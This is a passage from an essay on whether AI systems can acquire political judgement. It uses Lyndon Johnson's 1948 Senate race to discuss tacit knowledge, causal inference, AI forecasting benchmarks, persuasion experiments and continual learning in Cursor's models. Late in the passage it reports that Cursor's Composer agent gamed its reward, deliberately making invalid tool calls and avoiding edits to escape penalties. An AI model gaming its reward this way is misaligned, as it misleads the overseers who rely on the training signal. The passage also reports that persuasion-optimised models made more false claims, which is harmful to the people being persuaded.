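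Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to say how. He cited an experiment in which psychologists showed people many nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they couldn't identify the syllables when questioned. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to something else, as a pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music. Someone given a list of the cues would still need the skill to use them together, and applying a rule for combining them would also take skill.

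This explains why Johnson couldn't have written a complete manual, but a neural network can also learn from examples. It can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone specifying how. The economist David Autor, who in 2014 named the difficulty of automating such skills "Polanyi's paradox", counted machine learning as one of the ways around it. But a network needs many examples with their results, and there are very few recordings of senators changing their minds in a cloakroom, compared with billions of photographs of faces.

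Friedrich Hayek was interested in knowledge that people could easily put into words but that nobody could collect in time. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gave the examples of a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. He was arguing against central economic planning. A planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and decisions often depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

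However, an AI adviser can work inside a campaign rather than in a distant planning office. A company can give every campaign a copy of its model, and the staff can tell it what they heard that morning. Johnson did something similar with polls, buying them weekly from two or three firms when most campaigns paid for three or four polls in total. Hayek's argument shows that such facts can't be in the model's training, but not that the model would have trouble learning them. There would still be some difficulty, because people on the spot often don't realise a fact is worth reporting until a decision depends on it.

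In *Political Judgement*, a 1957 radio talk, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin asked what Bismarck, Talleyrand and Franklin Roosevelt had that Newton and Einstein lacked. His answer was an ability to see a mass of changing, overlapping details as one pattern, including what each person involved was likely to do next. He thought they knew a situation the way a conductor knows an orchestra or parents know their children, rather than by analysing it as a chemist analyses the contents of a test tube. He also thought general laws were of little use to them because what mattered was how the situation differed from all others.

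Berlin chose his examples from people already famous for success, which makes judgement hard to separate from luck. Without the 200 votes discovered in Box 13, Johnson would have gone home to run his radio station, and few people would now cite his political judgement. Berlin also offered no way to measure judgement, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested experts on their forecasts. If judgement means combining thousands of faint clues into one impression, that is no reason to think a neural network can't have it.

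Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three things. Knowledge is relationally tacit when people could explain it but haven't, for example because they are keeping it secret or don't realise the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi had given a formula for balancing a bicycle that no rider could use, and Collins replied that riders could follow it if everything happened slowly enough, as it might on an asteroid with almost no gravity. A machine that calculates faster than people can follow it at normal speed. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another, which varies from place to place and keeps changing. Collins thought that people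 acquire this knowledge only by living among those who have it, and that nobody knew how to make a machine do the same.

Collins's account is the most useful of the four for judging an AI, because it separates obstacles for people from obstacles for any learner. But his main claim about machines looks weaker now that language models have absorbed so many social conventions from text. His own career gives a reason to expect that language can teach this much. After years of conversation with physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered questions about their field so well that physicists couldn't reliably tell his answers from a physicist's, although he had never done the work. The people he learned from could correct him, however, whereas a model in pretraining only reads. It also misses any customs that arise after its training data ends, unless it can learn them in use.

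### Five parts of Johnson's expertise

Asking where a model could get each of Johnson's advantages gives a clearer answer than asking whether political judgement as a whole can be learned.

| Part | Example | Text | Simulation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lessons | Don't let your opponent see the number to beat | Enough | Useful for practice | Not needed |
| Skills never written down | When to push a senator and when to coax | Supplies part | Supplies part, if the simulated people are realistic | The surest source |
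| Private local facts | What Parr wanted and what he could deliver | Only once somebody writes them down | Can't supply them | Needed, if only to ask |
| Effects of actions not yet tried | Whether a helicopter wins votes | Gives grounds for a guess | Depends on the designer's guess | Needed, and one campaign may not be enough |
| Trust and favours owed | Parr's gratitude for a pardon | Can't supply them | Can't supply them | The only way to earn them |

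The unwritten skills are what Polanyi and Berlin had in mind. As leader of the Senate's Democrats in the 1950s, Johnson was famous for "the treatment", a mixture of flattery, threats and exaggerated expressions delivered at close range. Gerald Ford, then a Republican congressman, recalled that Johnson's voice and movements "made it hard to say no". A model that works through text can't stand over anyone, but that limits how it can deliver an argument more than what it can know about people. As president, Johnson also secretly recorded hundreds of hours of telephone calls, and a model could learn from his timing and tone in them even if nobody had put the skill into words.

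The recordings contain what Johnson said to a senator and what the senator replied, but not what the senator would have replied had Johnson said something else. More hours of recordings wouldn't fill that gap. A simulated senator could respond to the alternative, but only according to its designers' assumptions.

Some of Johnson's apparent skill at persuasion was really the power to do favours. George Smathers, a senator and friend of his, remarked that Johnson's "persuasion" often meant getting senators onto the committees they wanted, arranging campaign contributions or even finding them honorary degrees. Someone who studied only the conversations might attribute an agreement to the way Johnson talked when he had actually secured it with a committee seat.

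Favours mattered in 1948 too. In 1944, Stevenson, as governor, had refused to appoint Parr's friend as a district attorney, and Parr never forgave him. Two years later, Johnson helped Parr get a pardon for tax evasion. This history is useful to know, and anyone can now read it, but Parr's gratitude was itself an asset to Johnson, as much as the money he received from George and Herman Brown, whose construction firm he had helped to win government contracts. Parr would have owed a model nothing, even if it had been given every fact about him. An AI adviser could draw on Parr's gratitude by suggesting that Johnson telephone him, but an AI working on its own behalf would have to earn such gratitude, which takes time however fast it learns.

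Private facts are easier to pass on, but people may have good reasons to hide them. Salas kept quiet about Box 13 for almost three decades, so no model trained on everything published by 1970 could have learned his story. But the Texas Observer (1977) found an FBI memo from 3 August 1948, before the runoff, about two complaints that Salas had bullied election supervisors in the first primary. Anyone on Stevenson's side who had seen that memo would have known which precinct to watch. This was concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. A model would have needed access to a file or an official willing to talk to get it, but no special political skill.

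The helicopter is a different case because in early 1948 nobody knew whether campaigning in one would work. No Texas campaign had tried it. Johnson made about 370 landings in five weeks and reached an estimated 175,000 rural voters. Matteson repeats a story about an old man in Kickapoo who stared at Johnson as he talked about farm prices but didn't hear a word. The man then told his wife that Johnson might make a good senator if he could keep the helicopter from chopping his head off. A well-read model could have predicted a crowd from the history of travelling shows and early aeroplanes. Only a trial could show whether the crowd would vote for Johnson, and his own trial didn't show this clearly because he was also spending heavily on radio and advertisements.

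Like a model, a clever stranger who arrived in Texas in 1948 would have lacked the private facts, the favours and the results of untried actions. For these, the useful comparison is how fast each would catch up.

### When the records fit two different worlds

A model trained on the result of every election ever held could still be unable to determine whether an action works. Suppose the records show that candidates who visit voters at home win 70 per cent of their races and other candidates win 40 per cent. One possible explanation is that visits help, so that any candidate would have a 70 per cent chance of winning with them and a 40 per cent chance without them.

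In another world, visiting has no effect. Strong candidates win 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent, whether or not they visit anybody. But strong candidates enjoy meeting voters, so 80 per cent of those who visit are strong, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. The records then show

P(win | visits) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

P(win | no visits) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

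These are the same figures as before. The difference appears only when somebody changes who visits. Take 1,000 candidates, half of whom visit voters:

| | Visiting causes the difference | Visiting does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wins among the 500 who visit | 350 | 350 |
| Wins among the 500 who don't | 200 | 200 |
| Wins if all 1,000 are made to visit | 700 | 550 |

No method of analysis can get around this if it has only these records. Let *e* be a learner's estimate of how much visiting raises the chance of winning. The true value is 0.3 in one world and 0 in the other. For any number *e*,

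|*e* − 0.3| + |*e* − 0| ≥ 0.3.

Because both worlds produce the same records, the learner makes the same estimates in both, so its average error must be at least 0.15 in one of them. This holds whether the learner is a historian or a neural network of any size, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

A simulator built from the records has the same weakness, since its designer has to decide whether visits work. An agent that practised a billion campaigns in a simulator where visits work would learn to knock on doors, and in a simulator where they don't, it would learn not to. Both simulators would pass a test against past elections.

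If the records also showed how strong each candidate was before the campaign, a reader could settle the question by comparing strong candidates who visited with strong candidates who didn't. In the second world, both groups would win 80 per cent of the time. But the groups may still differ in some way that nobody noted. Choosing at random who visits is more reliable, because it makes strong candidates about equally common in both groups. With 50 candidates in each group, a true effect of 30 points would be about three times as large as the typical chance difference.

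The argument shows only that counting wins can't replace other knowledge about campaigning. A model could still be right about visiting, because its training also included candidates' memoirs and it has general knowledge of how people respond to strangers at the door. Johnson couldn't rely on counting wins either, since he saw far fewer elections than any archive contains, and most of what he saw was just as ambiguous.

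### Learning from text how to experiment

Many records already contain experiments. Scientific papers describe what happened when someone deliberately changed one thing, programmers' discussions describe which change fixed a bug, and political records include persuasion trials. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that an experiment still provides experimental evidence to someone who only reads about it. They were replying to people such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that learning from statistics alone can't support reasoning about actions and experiments.

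Published experiments cover only what somebody has tried, so Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a learner could learn how to experiment and apply that skill to something new. They built a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, and changed at random which variables influenced which in every episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used what it found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records of its actions, and never took an action of its own during training.

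D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the training records. The network then acted for itself in worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had gone with the best result or following correlations. It needed to experiment at this stage because watching the variables was not enough.

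In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination. A good campaign manager does a more complex version of this when deciding which few things are worth testing.

The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In the game they described, an object earns a reward if it is the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the player has to experiment to discover which of the three counts. Chinchilla saw four worked examples, which used only two of the features. It could then solve games in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. Explanations also helped the trained agents. When an object was unique in every respect, so that the rewards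 couldn't show which feature mattered, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape.

This result weakens the claim that a learner must act in the world before it can learn how to find things out, since neither the network nor Chinchilla was trained with RL. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models that also practise acting to learn more robust strategies, so they don't conclude that acting is unnecessary in training. AI companies build environments in the hope that models will learn such strategies.

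The artificial worlds were also much easier to learn than Texas politics. They had a handful of variables and no loops of cause and effect. The agent could try everything once before anything was at stake, and no opponent was watching. A campaign has to experiment on the voters it is trying to win, and if an experiment works, the other side may copy it.

Still, Johnson could have learned more from his helicopter. His staff could have listed 740 small towns, drawn lots to choose the 370 where he would land, and compared the two groups after the July primary, with five weeks left before the runoff. If his share of the vote typically varied by 15 points from town to town, the comparison would have measured the effect of a landing to within about one point either way. A model that had learned from books how to run an experiment could have suggested this without any experience of Texas, though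 somebody would have had to tell it that the returns from Parr's counties were unreliable.

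## Forecasting and persuasion: the parts of political judgement that can be measured

Patel's example is based on the assumption that a long career in politics gives a person good judgement. Psychologists have tested this for one part of judgement, forecasting, and found that experience helps much less than most people expect. AI systems now forecast political events about as well as the best human forecasters, and they can change strangers' minds in conversation. Politicians need other abilities too, but researchers have learned to measure these two.

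### Whether experience improves judgement

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting predictions that he could check later. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Typically, they gave a probability to each of three outcomes: that something would rise, fall or stay about the same. By 2003, Tetlock had more than 27,000 forecasts.

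The experts did only slightly better than if they had given every answer the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than experts in other fields who followed the news. The experts did beat undergraduates who had read short briefings, so knowledge helped, but apparently only up to the level of an attentive newspaper reader. Their style of thinking mattered more. Experts who combined many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

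Someone defending Johnson could reply that he didn't need to predict distant events. He needed to know whether a senator would give in if he pushed harder that afternoon, which is a different skill, and Tetlock didn't test it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives a reason to take this reply seriously. It was written by two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors in expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Someone who picks shares gets plenty of practice but has few reliable cues. A nurse who looks after premature babies can learn to spot an infection before tests detect it, because sick babies look different in consistent ways and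 the nurse soon finds out which babies were sick.

By this standard, Johnson's feel for other senators could well have been real expertise. The Senate had 96 members for most of his time there, he talked to them constantly, and he could see within seconds how a senator took a remark and within days how that senator voted. He ran too few campaigns to develop his sense of how to win a state in the same way. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are also close to what RL needs, so a machine with access to the same conversations could probably learn the parts of politics in which experience makes people wise.

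### How forecasters are scored, and how AI compares

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, (*p* − *y*)². Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gives an event, and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that put the chance of a diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran by 30 June at 20 per cent. There was no meeting, so the model scored 0.2² = 0.04. If there had been one, it would have scored 0.8² = 0.64. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

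The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't affect *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how unpredictable the event is, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction therefore worsens the score on average.

ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI with people, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in training. Its human standard is the superforecasters, whom Tetlock and his colleagues identified as unusually accurate through forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026, the Forecasting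 Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Harford gives the scores that autumn on the project's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" gets 50. The typical superforecaster had 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation a little over 61. Even the best of these scores is far from perfect. A forecaster would get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to everything that didn't.

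Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, though they do better in teams. The AI systems answered different questions later, so comparing the two groups relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

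Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets. On these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than repeating the price would have, and none clearly beat it, including the superforecasters. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that markets are hard to beat as that AI forecasts poorly.

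The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
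| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A gap as small as the last one could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In another Metaculus contest that summer, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first.

The most accurate systems are therefore roughly level with very good human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months. This counts against the idea that a forecaster needs to have lived through many political events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that language models still lack people's tacit knowledge of how things tend to go, but he now thinks this matters less for forecasting than he used to. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis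 would take too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's agent read Amharic election results in documents from the Ethiopian electoral board.

This advantage is smaller when the past is a poor guide. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics during 2026. AI solved one that autumn.

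### Training forecasters on events that are already over

A model can practise forecasting the same political event many times, even though the event can't be replayed. A researcher takes a question whose answer is now known and gives the model only the news that was available before a certain date. The model's forecast can't have affected the event, so the known outcome is the right answer for every attempt. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated about 50,000 questions from news articles to enlarge the supply. In those experiments, a reward for the right answer plus the Brier score worked better than the Brier score alone, because the Brier score gives a model that is unsure of everything very little reward for guessing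 correctly.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each event, the model made forecasts as of several different dates, searching only the news published by then. On later events, its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The questions had several possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so spreading the probabilities evenly scored 0.771. Training on only one date per event gave 0.668, and using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model in general, scored 0.624.

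The researchers then tested whether the model had learned to find better evidence or to draw better conclusions from it. Other models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles found by the trained model than with articles found by the untrained version. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and more than half of that gain remained when the models saw no articles. A general habit of caution may explain much of it.

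Small details of training can spoil this habit. Many RL systems divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores within its group. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90 per cent, and a model's attempts range from 85 to 95 per cent. If the event happens, the attempts' Brier scores differ by at most 0.02. If it doesn't, they differ by up to 0.18, nine times as much. The event is also nine times as likely to happen as not, so the pushes towards higher and lower forecasts cancel out and the model stays near 90 per cent. Dividing by the spread makes the push about equally strong in both cases, and because the event usually happens, the model drifts towards certainty. Ye and colleagues found this overconfidence in practice, although the answers the model rated most likely were right about as often as before.

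Afifi and colleagues used this kind of training on an open Qwen model, with 2,113 Polymarket questions, 40 per cent of them political. They reported that it beat every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, better than all of them, and the market scored 0.189. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by leaving out any that market prices showed to be nearly settled. They also used a filter to remove pages that might reveal the outcome, which could remove useful evidence as well. In the example about Trump and Iran, it blocked both pages the model tried to open. Training did make the model's stated confidence more realistic, and the trained model nearly always gave an answer, whereas the untrained version failed to do so a fifth of the time.

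A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. If something with a 20 per cent chance happens, a reckless forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and a sound forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64, where lower is better. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding one outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies that outcome. Over thousands of questions, the luck averages out. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes giving more frequent feedback by having another model score each stage of the forecaster's reasoning. This feedback can be given before the event is decided, but it trains the forecaster to produce reasoning that a language model rates highly, which might not be the reasoning that predicts events best.

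### FutureSim: updating as the news arrives

These experiments test whether training on old questions improves forecasts on new ones. A politician also has to adapt as news comes in. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. An agent starts with 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, such as who will win a certain election, and has to think of the possible answers itself. Each simulated day, it can search the news published so far, change any forecast and see which questions have been settled. Over the three months, 244,000 new articles arrive.

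GPT-5.5 did best, rating the right answer most likely about 25 per cent of the time. The new information helped, since the model scored 17.9 per cent without it. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.5 each question afresh, one day before the answer came out, it got 31.2 per cent right, even though it had access to the same news in both cases. Part of the difference may be that it could work on one question at a time, whereas in the replay it had to choose which of hundreds of forecasts to revisit.

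Another experiment suggests that earlier forecasts also hindered the agents. Goel and colleagues started every agent with the poor forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Most improved, but none scored as well as they would have by making no forecasts, even though they kept receiving feedback that their results were bad. Agents sometimes treated explanations in their own notes as established facts. Notes still helped on balance, since all three models tested without them did worse. In *AlphaBet*, by contrast, carrying notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the training never rewarded a note for improving a later forecast.

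FutureSim thus gives some support to Patel's complaint about learning on the job, but it tested models from spring 2026. Models from that period also failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers, and within months their successors had learned to, so the FutureSim experiment might well turn out differently with a current model.

### Changing people's minds

Johnson's other measurable skill was persuasion, which researchers can test without waiting for events to unfold. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared those who did with people who had no such conversation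 to measure how much the model had changed their views.

Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 per cent, and the right instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to information about the person added less than one point. The most effective training method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. With every method combined, a conversation moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up a month later, a little over a third of the effect of such conversations remained.

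Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, but a larger share of those claims was wrong. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling GPT-4o to concentrate on information reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Training a model only to change minds could therefore make it less accurate.

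Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run during real campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. These are large effects for a short conversation, though people who have agreed to take part in a study pay more attention than most voters would.

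The trials weaken the link Patel draws between learning and exact replay. A model can't restart a conversation with the same voter from the same point, but it can talk to thousands of similar voters and choose its arguments at random, which shows which arguments work on average. Because feedback comes within minutes, both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. A company willing to experiment on people's political views could train a model on such conversations as readily as on many office tasks.

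### Why a campaign's strategy is harder to learn

A campaign adviser needs to know what will happen if the candidate does one thing instead of another. AI was weaker at such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around late 2025, according to Alexander, and the experts he consulted thought it was improving but still behind the top superforecasters. Even a correct forecast that the economy will do badly if a certain party wins can mislead about the party's effect, as election records can, because voters may turn to that party when the economy is already failing. Researchers can't check what would have followed from a choice nobody made, so the institute is testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which it can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

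Real elections allow nothing of the kind, and their results contain surprisingly little information. Suppose a choice, such as attacking the opponent early, raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. That would be a valuable discovery for any campaign. To detect it, a researcher could draw lots to decide which campaigns attack early and compare how often the two groups win. With the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect, the number of elections needed in each group is

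*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²,

where *p₁* = 0.50 and *p₂* = 0.55. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two standards. This gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 elections in each group and 3,120 altogether. If 40 close congressional races every two years took part, the trial would last 156 years, and by then voters would hardly resemble those at the start.

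Recording the margin of victory instead of just the winner helps, but the trial would still take about a century because it would need about 990 elections in each group, assuming margins follow a bell curve.

The better solution is to study voters instead of elections. Suppose that a conversation raises support for a candidate from 50 to 55 per cent among the people who have it. The percentages are the same as before, so the same formula gives about 1,560 per group, but these are now voters, and a campaign could find that many in a single town. If the conversation reached a tenth of the electorate, it would raise the candidate's overall share by half a point. In an evenly matched race where the final share typically differs from expectations by four points, that would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. A campaign could therefore measure the effect of the conversation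 with a few thousand voters, while measuring it from election results would take a century.

This is a strong reply to the argument that politics gives too little feedback to learn from. Johnson's weekly polls were an early attempt to get such feedback, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss the effects of most single decisions. Campaigns today can also count donations, replies and volunteers, and a model can read every conversation their canvassers report.

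But the signals that come quickly measure what the campaign wants only imperfectly. Persuasion fades, and most of it may be gone by election day. Opponents can also answer an argument once they have heard it. Some of the biggest choices can't be tested on one group of voters and withheld from another. When Johnson moved to the right in 1948, the whole state could see it, so there was no comparison group. Like Johnson, a model would have to judge such a choice by combining what it knows of voters, opponents and earlier campaigns, and it would seldom find out whether it had judged well.

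### Coalitions and trust

Johnson's work in the Senate depended on building coalitions among people who knew him, wanted different things and would have to deal with him again. The nearest thing to a test of this skill is *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program trained by RL, played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

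Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied further games between Cicero and people in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and concluded that Cicero won mainly because it chose better moves. People were still better at persuasion and deception. As with Johnson's favours, judging by the results alone would overstate how much the talking contributed. *Diplomacy* is also simpler than the Senate because every player wants the same thing, territory, and everyone can see who has it.

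Newer models bargained well in Andon Labs' shop simulator, but its suppliers wanted only money, which made their lies easier to anticipate. Neither the simulator nor the real shops required an agent to hold an alliance together for months while its members' interests shifted.

Judging whom to trust is especially hard to measure because the feedback is one-sided. A politician who confides in someone may find out whether that person keeps a secret, but one who doesn't never learns whether the suspicion was fair. A politician can therefore distrust the wrong people for a whole career without seeing any evidence of the mistake, and a model trained on records of that career would learn the same mistake. Researchers could avoid this problem in an experiment by randomly choosing whom participants must trust, but few politicians would agree to take part.

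## Learning from deployment: Cursor Tab and changes to a model's weights

Cursor's autocomplete model, Cursor Tab, suggests edits to code, and programmers show within seconds whether they wanted them, whereas a politician may never learn whether a colleague deserved trust. Cursor uses the programmers' responses to retrain the model throughout the day, so its weights keep changing after release. What Tab learns is useful to all its users, but Patel is more interested in what differs from one workplace to the next. Researchers spent much of 2026 looking for ways to train such workplace-specific experience into a model's weights, and their results are promising but fragile.

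### How Cursor Tab learns from its users

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They wanted to eliminate unhelpful suggestions because these distract programmers. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict the programmer's next edit, and in those cases Tab should show nothing.

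Cursor could have trained a second model to filter out bad suggestions, but it used RL to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Nobody tells the model how to estimate *p*. It gets better at this because better estimates earn more reward. (The real reward also depends on things like the size of the suggestion.)

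This kind of RL updates a model using that model's own behaviour, so data from an older version is of little use. After each update, Cursor sends the new version to its users and collects fresh responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, in which 25 to 33 million requests arrive at the average rate. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones.

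The task isn't grindable in Patel's strict sense, because nobody can return a programmer to the same moment and try a different suggestion. But Tab still learns from millions of similar moments, much as a persuasion model can learn from thousands of similar voters.

### One objective for everyone

Tab can learn from so many people because every keypress provides the same kind of information, which is whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. If programmers accept 30 per cent of some kind of suggestion, a million examples are enough to estimate that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. If a small team's own convention comes up only a hundred times, the team can estimate the acceptance rate for those suggestions only to within about nine points. Patel argues that this is why products that learn after release have all learned the same thing from a huge number of users. A person may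 be able to learn plenty from a single session that contains too little data to train a model in this way.

Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, makes a similar complaint in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what a shared copy learns. A shared model can partly solve this problem by learning to infer a team's habits from the code on the screen, but it can't infer from that code that the team plans to abandon one of its tools next month.

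The start-up Engram trains a separate model for each team, as its staff explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. It uses adapters, which are typically small sets of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays the same. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts online, expects the first products with continual learning to change perhaps a hundredth as many weights as the full model has, because a server can then still process many users' requests together.

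In March 2026, Cursor reported that it was also retraining Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a company can simulate an agent's computer quite faithfully, but not the person who directs the agent. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

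Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Cursor now wants to train Composer on longer tasks and adapt it to particular organisations. Both plans would leave fewer responses to learn from, and Cursor already needs large batches because the responses are noisy.

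### Context, notes and weights

An agent can keep what it learns on a job in three places.

| | Session's context | Written notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hold | The model's working memory of the text so far | Whatever the model wrote down | Changes in how the model behaves |
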